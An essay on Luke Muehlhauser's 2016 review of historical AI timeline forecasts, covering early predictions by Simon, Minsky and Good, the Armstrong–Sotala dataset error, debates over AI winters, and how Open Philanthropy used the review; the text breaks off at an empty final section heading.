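# Luke Muehlhauser's review of past AI forecasts, and how later forecasts have fared

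## The question, the method and the collection of forecasts

AI timelines are estimates of when some advanced level of artificial intelligence will arrive. Researchers and writers have published such estimates since the 1950s, and the dates given in several of the oldest have passed without the predicted AI arriving. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) is a short historical study of these forecasts. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker (now Coefficient Giving) that was then looking into the risks of advanced AI and wanted to think more clearly about how soon such AI might arrive. The list of findings appeared in May 2016 as a new section on an older page about timelines. The full review is dated September 2016, when it was updated.

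Muehlhauser wanted to test an argument he had encountered, that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too early as well and should be pushed back. This argument depends on the over-optimism having actually recurred. If it was limited to the field's first couple of decades, the case for discounting current forecasts is much weaker.

### What it takes to call a forecast wrong

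The forecasts concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Muehlhauser, following the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, takes to be AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as a typical person. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) suggests a stricter version. For 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, the machine must match the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. Forecasters are rarely this exact, so two people who name 2040 and 2060 may have different machines in mind. For the same reason, the review mostly uses the phrase "HLMI (or something like it)".

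A forecast can be over-optimistic, meaning that it predicts AI will arrive earlier than it does. It can also be overconfident, meaning that its range is too narrow or its probabilities too extreme, in either direction. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2040, and that two people made forecasts in 2000. Alice's best guess was 2020, with 90% confidence in the range 2005 to 2070. Bob's was 2060, with 90% confidence in the range 2055 to 2065. Alice was over-optimistic by twenty years, but her range included 2040. Bob's guess was twenty years too late, and his range was too narrow to include the actual date.

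Even Bob's miss doesn't prove he was overconfident, because one in ten good 90% ranges should miss. Judging calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen) requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 100 90% ranges and only 60 contain the true date, the ranges are too narrow.

Early AI forecasts almost never came with stated probabilities. Someone who said "within twenty years" in 1960 had proved too optimistic by 1980, but might have been 55% sure or 99% sure. The mathematician I. J. Good gave a range in 1959 (twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so roughly 13 to 30 years), but he didn't attach a probability to it. The record can therefore show that forecasters were over-optimistic, but it can hardly show whether they were overconfident. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026),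 a report from the research organization RAND, still lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses.

Until HLMI exists, it is also true that only forecasts that put it too early can be proved wrong. A forecast of 2150, for example, can't fail before then unless HLMI arrives early, whereas a forecast of 1980 has already failed. Any tally of failed AI predictions will therefore lean towards over-optimism, regardless of how the forecasters reasoned.

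### How Muehlhauser worked

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI, then tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He often found discrepancies between what people had written and what later authors reported. He also asked himself how he would have responded to the hype and to its critics had he been forecasting at the time. This is the weakest part of the method, as he acknowledges, because nobody can read a 1965 critique of AI without being influenced by what happened in the following fifty years.

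Muehlhauser calls his investigation "necessarily incomplete and non-systematic". He did not collect figures on funding or compare successive editions of AI textbooks, and he lacked time for Margaret Boden's large 2006 history of the field. He had also not yet asked the field's surviving founders what they had expected. He spent most of his effort on the earliest years, so he covers the 1970s to the 2000s in less depth. He says he can't easily summarize all the evidence behind his impressions, and is curious whether others who read similar sources would form the same ones.

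His five findings, briefly:

- AI hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions of those years.
- After about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss HLMI as a medium-term possibility, in part because the early failure had taught them caution.
- The boom of the early 1980s seems to have been about expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to one narrow task), not about HLMI.
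- The standard collection of individual forecasts is not very diverse, with about 70% of it coming from three groups.
- Muehlhauser can't say whether the critics of the day would have persuaded him, though he guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have.

If the 1980s boom was not about HLMI, the history contains only one clear wave of over-optimism about HLMI, which makes it hard to argue that there is a cycle. This conclusion depends on interpreting histories and quotations, and counting forecasts might settle the matter instead.

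### The 65 forecasts

The collection that Muehlhauser examined comes from AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. He sorted its 65 forecasts into four groups.

| Group | Forecasts | Share of 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| Futurists of the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed, 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
| Other | 19 (the review prints 29) | 29% |

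The printed figure of 29 for "other" can't be right, because it brings the total to 75 instead of 65. It should almost certainly be 19. The first three rows add up to 46, which is 71% of 65 and fits the "about 70%" in the findings, but only 61% of 75.

The futurists were a fairly close-knit group. They discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or regularly talked with people who did. Kruel, himself a transhumanist, interviewed a more varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But he asked everyone roughly the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser is tempted to treat those 23 forecasts as a single survey.

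The collection contains very few forecasts that can test a claim about repeated hype. Five come from the founders. Three date from between 1971 and 1992, a period that includes the whole expert-systems boom, and two of those are by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Most of the rest were too recent to check.

The way the forecasts came together matters too. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the original data for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a heavy participant in Extropy Chat. The searchers found what was close at hand. Muehlhauser thinks that people from the machine learning community might have come back with a fairly different set, and he ran into several qualifying forecasts that the collection lacks.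 (He had a hand in its origins himself: Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, thanks Muehlhauser and the Institute for commissioning and paying for the work.)

This probably makes the sample look more optimistic than the field was. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the forecasts made since 2000 by researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human breadth) have a median of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Surveys have a similar problem because, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out, most people who answer questions about AGI already think it is a serious topic.

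### What Armstrong and Sotala concluded, and the error

The collection held 95 timeline forecasts before AI Impacts edited it, and that earlier version was the basis of a much-cited paper by Armstrong and Sotala (2012). *How We're Predicting AI* reduced each forecast to one date. If a forecaster gave a range, Stuart Armstrong took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with 50% probability, he took that year. This involves a fair amount of judgement. AI Impacts notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart under such a rule, though the two speakers probably mean much the same.

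Armstrong and Sotala drew several conclusions:

- Forecasts cluster at 15 to 25 years ahead. In their count, 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) fell 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction.
- Experts are indistinguishable from non-experts.
- Recent forecasts also resemble the 15 that had already failed, so they probably share the same flaws.
- The "Maes-Garreau law", on which people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, finds no support. Of 55 forecasts where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

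The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. Exactly 62 forecasts had that entry and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts. Somebody had used this column to classify the forecasters as experts or non-experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

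Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by what they actually did:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but forecasts from people inside and outside the field no longer look alike. Outsiders were far more likely to name a remote date. This removes the evidence that the two groups were interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the insiders were right.

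The clustering remains after the correction because it doesn't depend on the labels. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 lie 16 to 25 years ahead, whoever made them. But the pattern now looks less universal. It is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, and the people who searched for forecasts moved in circles full of both. Among other AI researchers, the share of forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead is barely higher than the share more than 75 years ahead. The correction doesn't change the result on the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts found the same result in the edited data, where the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is close to zero (−0.017).

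AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison with failed forecasts. If forecasters in 1985, 1995 and 2005 all split evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years, the failures by 2012 would be two batches of 10-year forecasts (from 1985 and 1995), one batch of 20-year forecasts (from 1985) and no 30-year forecasts. The failures would look much shorter than the full set, even though forecasters' habits had not changed. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failures and the full set look the same, so the later forecasts must differ from the earlier ones, which is close to the opposite of what they inferred.

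Sotala maintains that the broader verdict on experts stands, since they disagree widely, many of their past predictions failed, and psychologists have found that expertise develops poorly without feedback. That seems a fair case for wide uncertainty, but a weaker one for pushing every forecast later, because experts whose forecasts are spread across a century are not all wrong in the same direction. It also doesn't measure overconfidence. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, and Armstrong's post about the preprint lists "the general overconfidence of experts" among the lessons, but five cases can only illustrate a tendency.

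The faulty result is still cited despite having been corrected. In July 2016 Muehlhauser cut a phrase about experts and novices from a quotation on his timelines page. But almost nine years after Grace's post, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the study for the claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts. DeepMind's researchers use it to argue that timelines are uncertain, a conclusion that doesn't need the faulty comparison.

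### Always twenty years away

Muehlhauser was not convinced by the joke that AI is always twenty years off, but he suggested a weaker version, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon when there is no clear path to the technology, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. He had raised this idea in October 2015, before the historical review. Eyeballing a chart of forecasts and surveys, he added that the median predicted date seemed to have moved about one year later per calendar year, while staying 10 to 50 years away.

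A forecaster can push back the predicted date of HLMI by a year every year without making an error of reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has a constant chance of about 2.3% of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 30 years. If a year passes without HLMI, the median wait is still 30 years, so the median date moves back by one year. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable distributions look the same after time has passed. Steady slippage does suggest that forecasters were learning little from the progress they saw. That would be a reason to trust their dates less, but not a reason to move them in either direction.

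The slippage itself is not well established either. AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 cover similar lengths of time, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a span to reveal much of a trend. All six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This fits an early period of over-optimism better than a habit that never changed. Muehlhauser suggested checking old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, to see whether people fall back on a window of 10 to 50 years whenever they are guessing.

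## What AI researchers predicted from 1956 to the 1980s

Most of the evidence for early over-optimism comes from a handful of people. The field of AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Muehlhauser got the impression from histories of the field that some of its first researchers, though not all, thought HLMI might take only a couple of decades. This was partly because several of them believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, so they saw progress in chess as progress on everything else. Some also expected to learn fairly soon how the human mind works.

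### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the earliest of the well-known predictions in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon told the audience that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he did give dates for narrower predictions in the same talk, for example that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value.

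The undated sentence is easily confused with the ten-year predictions. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957: When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes it and then remarks on the extreme changes that the two men expected within about ten years. Still, someone who expects a computer chess champion in ten years probably doesn't think that general AI is a century away, and Muehlhauser reads the talk as optimistic about the next few decades. The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

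The mathematician Richard Bellman quickly objected to the speech in a letter to the journal that had printed it. Bellman (1958), in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, summarized his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge in turn.

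Marvin Minsky of MIT was more careful at first. In 1961 he said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016, so read literally, the prediction allowed 55 years. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997. This later prediction, which appears in Minsky's own book and is about AI in general, was wrong.

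I. J. Good is the most useful of the three because he gave numbers more than once. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he estimated that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 13 to 30 years, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He saw the huge number of neurons in the human cortex as an argument against success. His arguments for success were that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, that evolution had been a wasteful designer, and that programs on ordinary computers had already had some limited success.

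He returned to the subject several times:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Central date | Range | Wait until the central date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1972–1989 | 20 years |
| 1962 | A machine that can learn to design better machines, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 | None for the date | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, far better than any person at all intellectual work | None | "More probable than not" by 2000 | – |
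| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984–2004 | 24 years |

The machines in the table differ, but it seems fair to compare their dates because Good would have expected them to arrive close together. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it neared a critical size, and that many excellent ones would follow soon afterwards. Neither machine had arrived by the end of its range, which was 1989 for the first and 2004 for the second.

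Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved 16 years later, twice the shift that a constant yearly chance of success would produce. He had apparently concluded that the problem was harder than he had thought, but he hardly widened his range, which went from 17 years in 1959 to 20 in 1970. He was more cautious about the cost, which he estimated in 1962 at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

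The 1959 guess applied only if someone built the brain within the next 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He gave no exact probabilities, but suppose he was 60% sure of that, and 90% sure of his range if it happened. His overall probability for 1972 to 1989 would then be only 54%, so a miss would count little against him. A forecast that sounds confident can therefore be close to a coin flip. These invented numbers would also leave at most 6% for the seventy years after 1989, which is hard to defend.

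### "Any work that a man can do"

Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate the hype in some of the famous predictions, and he gives two main cases. One is Simon's claim, in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to discuss which jobs people would keep. Simon thought people would retain their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services, so perhaps he didn't have HLMI in mind.

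This defence doesn't really work, because comparative advantage is about what someone does *relatively* best, so a person can have a comparative advantage in a task that a machine does better. Simon's own example, which the economist Richard Langlois quotes at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), is a computer that is a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of human work if spent on arithmetic, but only 100 if spent on dictation. As long as computer time is scarce, it should go to arithmetic, and people should take the dictation even though the computer is faster at it.

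Elsewhere in the essay, Simon predicted more bluntly that "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would arrive in much less than 25 years. That capability would easily qualify as HLMI, which depends on what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them.

Simon's 25-year limit covered both mental and physical abilities, though he expected the physical ones to take longer. That order would be a better argument for softening the claim, but it doesn't change the limit. He thought it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, but said that "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" were much further off. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another line in which Simon expected more of the workforce to become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and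 less of it to be scientists and executives.

Simon's passage on comparative advantage shows that he did not foresee an economy without human workers. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about the division of labour have held up remarkably well. But Simon's prediction about what machines would be able to do was as bold as its reputation suggests, so the first wave of over-optimism was somewhat larger than Muehlhauser allows.

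### "Three to eight years"

His other case is much stronger. Brad Darrach wrote about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute for Life magazine in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970). He quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common response.

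Minsky denied having said it. According to the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, he wrote a rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Minsky had an obvious interest in denying it, but there are other reasons to distrust Darrach. The article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms, and pushing a ramp into place to reach a block. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems the whole time he was there. Crevier says the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months, misspelled its name (it was Shakey), and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

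Minsky may still have predicted three to eight years. Muehlhauser couldn't find the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that AI might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source that Muehlhauser found for Minsky saying so is from 1981. Even if Minsky did predict three to eight years, it may not have been a considered forecast, because he liked to provoke. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised using a remark only if Minsky repeated it three times. The 1967 book is better evidence of what Minsky believed, and its forecast was a generation.

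### The 1972 survey

The founders who made bold predictions may not have been typical, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The only survey from the period suggests that opinion was quite divided. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the leading British AI laboratory, in Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level:

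- 27% said within 20 years.
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median forecast was about 42 years, or 2014. The 20-year forecasts had failed by 1992 and the 50-year ones by 2022, so about 59% of the respondents were too early, and the rest could still be right.

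The survey answers were too optimistic on the whole, but they were far from the consensus Darrach described two years earlier, when everyone he asked supposedly agreed on the outcome and many gave a figure of 15 years. Nearly three quarters of Michie's respondents thought it would take more than 20. However, one survey from 1972 can't show what the field believed in 1960, and some respondents may already have lost their earlier optimism. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

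### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In many accounts, the backlash against this optimism came in 1973. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government ended its support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reduced its spending on AI. Periods like this, when both funding for AI and belief in it decline, are called "AI winters."

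But the histories that Muehlhauser read disagree about when the downturn began:

- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook, start the disappointment in 1966, when an official committee saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text and the US government cancelled its translation projects.
- Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.
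- The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI lab as growing explosively in 1974. By the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder.

They partly describe different things. Funding for translation dried up years before other funding did, and the mood in a laboratory need not follow either kind of funding. However, Muehlhauser found little disagreement about HLMI. By the early to mid-1970s, if not before, most researchers had begun to see how hard it would be to achieve. In 1977 McCarthy said that HLMI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years.

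Haigh goes further and argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the 1970s were a time of steady growth for AI. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, the ACM, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Its membership almost tripled to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age.

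Haigh also explains the famous funding cuts. He says the research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In the United States, Congress had barred the Pentagon's agency from funding research without a direct military use, which affected much more than AI. The few elite laboratories that had depended on this money suffered most, and their members later wrote the field's memoirs.

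This is good evidence against a general collapse of the field. It is weaker evidence about funding, because Haigh counts members, not dollars, and he accepts that the best-known laboratories may have struggled. It hardly affects Muehlhauser's finding about forecasts, because thousands of people can join a field while its senior researchers give up on reaching HLMI soon. Haigh also says that the early researchers "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" their methods. If anything, his revision makes the history look less like a regular cycle, since it removes one of the two busts.

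### What the 1980s boom was about

AI boomed in the early 1980s, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Its main product was the expert system. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers down as rules, ran the rules on test cases and corrected them where they failed. The best-known example, R1 (also called XCON), checked and completed customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It started with 480 rules and, by 1986, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

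Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about these narrow products rather than HLMI, though he calls the evidence mixed. Even the press was fairly restrained. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but mostly described how hard it was to make simple programs work.

Some of the most senior people in the field were worried. At a 1984 panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who designed R1) spoke of "deep unease" about inflated expectations. His worst case for the next five years was that military self-driving vehicles would fail, the Japanese project would achieve nothing and the start-ups would close. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened, as Haigh recounts in a later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went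 Bust*. The Pentagon abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it, and Digital had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. Haigh regards the two-decade slump that followed as the only real AI winter.

The panel fits Muehlhauser's reading, because its members remembered the failures of the 1960s and didn't want to repeat them. But their warning against hype implies that there was some, and it doesn't show exactly what the enthusiasts expected. Muehlhauser's other evidence is that the AI Impacts collection has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which is very few for a boom, even in such a patchy collection. All three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the human brain's, and they owed little to expert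 systems.

Most companies in the boom were not buying general AI, but at least one large project aimed at something close to it. Douglas Lenat's Cyc set out to give a machine enough everyday knowledge to go on learning by itself from books and newspapers. Lenat estimated that writing down the first encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. An American industrial consortium formed to compete with Japan backed the project.

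### The case for a recurring cycle

Many people still see the history as a series of booms and busts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes two AI winters and "how often AI researchers' hopes have been crushed". The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more careful version of the argument in *AI: great expectations* (1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine, while the expert-systems market was failing. He wrote that "with every bust there is a new boom" and that limited demonstrations tend to raise greater expectations than they deserve. This had happened with factory robots and then with expert systems, and he saw it starting again with neural networks, which had already had one boom in the early 1960s.

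On this view, it matters less whether people in a given boom were hoping for HLMI or for a better way to process orders, because they made the same mistake. They saw a program do well on a small, tidy problem and assumed most of the work was done. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 program, could hold an impressive conversation in English about a table of toy blocks, and researchers expected its methods to lead to a general understanding of language. They didn't, and Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue. Expert systems also failed outside the narrow range of their rules. Haigh's comparison of AI with computer graphics and databases supports Brooks's case too. People in the same era also made over-optimistic predictions about those two fields, which eventually surpassed them, but the early approaches to AI did not deliver what Simon had promised.

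This is a serious objection to treating the 1960s as a one-off. It is a reason to distrust anyone who concludes from an impressive demonstration that general intelligence will arrive within a few years. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts like Moravec's and Waltz's, which started from a trend in computing power and have to be judged on other grounds. It also doesn't show that people repeatedly announced dates for HLMI, which the argument for discounting today's dates usually assumes.

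Brooks republished the column in 2025 with a commentary. In 1988 he had made fun of the idea in a 1949 book that machines could be stenographers and translators. He had also mocked a 1962 prediction he attributed to Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, that people would soon program computers by talking to neural networks in English. Machines now do all of these things. When Brooks went back to Widrow's paper, he found only that people would teach the machine in "the language of men", and he admitted he had overstated the claim. He still thinks both predictions were unjustified when they were made, since nobody could have known that they would need decades of research and vastly more computing power.

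## Whether the early error could have been seen, and how Open Philanthropy used the review

A forecast that failed may still have been reasonable when it was made. This mattered to Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 was an outsider trying to judge, from reading and from conversations with researchers, how soon advanced AI might arrive. If a careful outsider in the 1960s would have believed Simon and Minsky, being careful might not protect Open Philanthropy much from a similar mistake. Muehlhauser therefore imagined doing the same job in the 1950s and 1960s, perhaps as an analyst for a large funder such as the Pentagon's research agency, and looked at the critics he could have read.

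### The critics an analyst could have read

One of the earliest critics was Mortimer Taube, a librarian whose book came out in 1961. Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a result in logic about statements that a formal system can't prove. Muehlhauser thought the obvious reply was that if the human brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine could be too. Taube never seems to answer this. He also argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have it, but he gave little reason for this beyond Gödel's theorem. Muehlhauser stopped reading at the fourth chapter, where Taube seemed to argue that machines can't learn while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

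Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report he wrote for RAND in 1965. Some histories of the field present him as badly misinformed, and others as right on many points, though he overstated some of them and took an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser expected to side with the detractors, because he had low hopes for a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the report, he concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of the AI methods of the 1960s were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to them, and those who did often misrepresented them in ways that anyone could catch by checking the original.

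Muehlhauser didn't have time to explain which arguments impressed him, so readers have to take this verdict on trust or read Dreyfus themselves. Dreyfus also often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. The distinction matters a lot to a forecaster, because a flaw in current methods delays AI only until someone finds better ones, and a critic can be right about the flaw without knowing how long that will take.

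Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had stronger credentials and had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop. At a panel discussion in 1961, he agreed that a computer can in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain if the brain is one, but said that the imitation might be very slow and would require a complete description of the brain, which nobody had. He suspected that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a simple job. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI fit this description fairly well, though Shannon didn't expect spectacular results from simulated neurons within a decade or two. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks he would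 have taken this view seriously, because Shannon's reputation was probably stronger than Simon's or Minsky's.

The 1961 discussion also includes a real outsider whom the optimists failed to persuade. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, began his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of the AI programs of the time. John McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. Minsky offered bets. He thought that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer about 2.9 million times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that with more memory the 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

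This exchange is better evidence than Muehlhauser's guesses about himself, because Pierce spoke without hindsight. A non-expert could evidently hear the case from two of the field's leaders and reject it. But Pierce made no forecast of his own and said he did not know what would happen, so crediting him with foreseeing a long wait would be too generous.

### Fifteen hours or forty

Muehlhauser concludes that he might well have believed the early hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and had mostly talked to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. Both figures are guesses, and the comparison doesn't separate how long he studied from whom he talked to. The choice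 of people may matter more, since 40 hours with Minsky might have misled him further.

An analyst at the time also had less reason to doubt a confident expert. People took long-range forecasting more seriously in the 1950s and 1960s than they do now, and the main research on how poorly experts predict the future, such as Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, did not yet exist.

Hindsight, which Muehlhauser admits he can't set aside, is a bigger problem. In 1965 he might have failed to follow Dreyfus's report, lost patience with its loose wording, or assumed that the experts had an answer he couldn't see. It seems quite likely that he wouldn't have opened it at all, since even in 2016 he expected it to be poor and read it only because he was studying the history. The choice of critics has a similar bias. Dreyfus and Shannon look impressive now because they turned out to be right, but an analyst who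 started with Taube could easily have decided that the sceptics had no case. The 40-hour verdict therefore looks somewhat generous.

### How Karnofsky answered the "false alarms" objection

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, used the review almost at once. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most of the world's jobs at roughly human cost would count. The term is broader than HLMI because it also includes AI that could only do scientific research, if the results changed the world enough. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would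 support at least 1%.

Some people had told him to discount researchers' views heavily because of the field's past "false alarms", and he used the review to answer them. He accepted that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, but he saw little evidence of this afterwards and thought they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. He thought even the early forecasts may have been rational, though they turned out wrong. He was still willing to discount researchers' claims somewhat, because people tend to be over-enthusiastic about their own field, but he didn't think the history gave much additional reason to do so.

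He could have made this argument more strongly, because he was defending such a low probability. Suppose someone in 1956 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, and made the same forecast again in 1976 and 1996. The chance of no such AI by 2016 would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so this forecaster should have expected sixty years without it. The history therefore counts heavily against people who were sure that AI was twenty years away, but hardly at all against people who gave it a small chance.

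### What the 10% rested on

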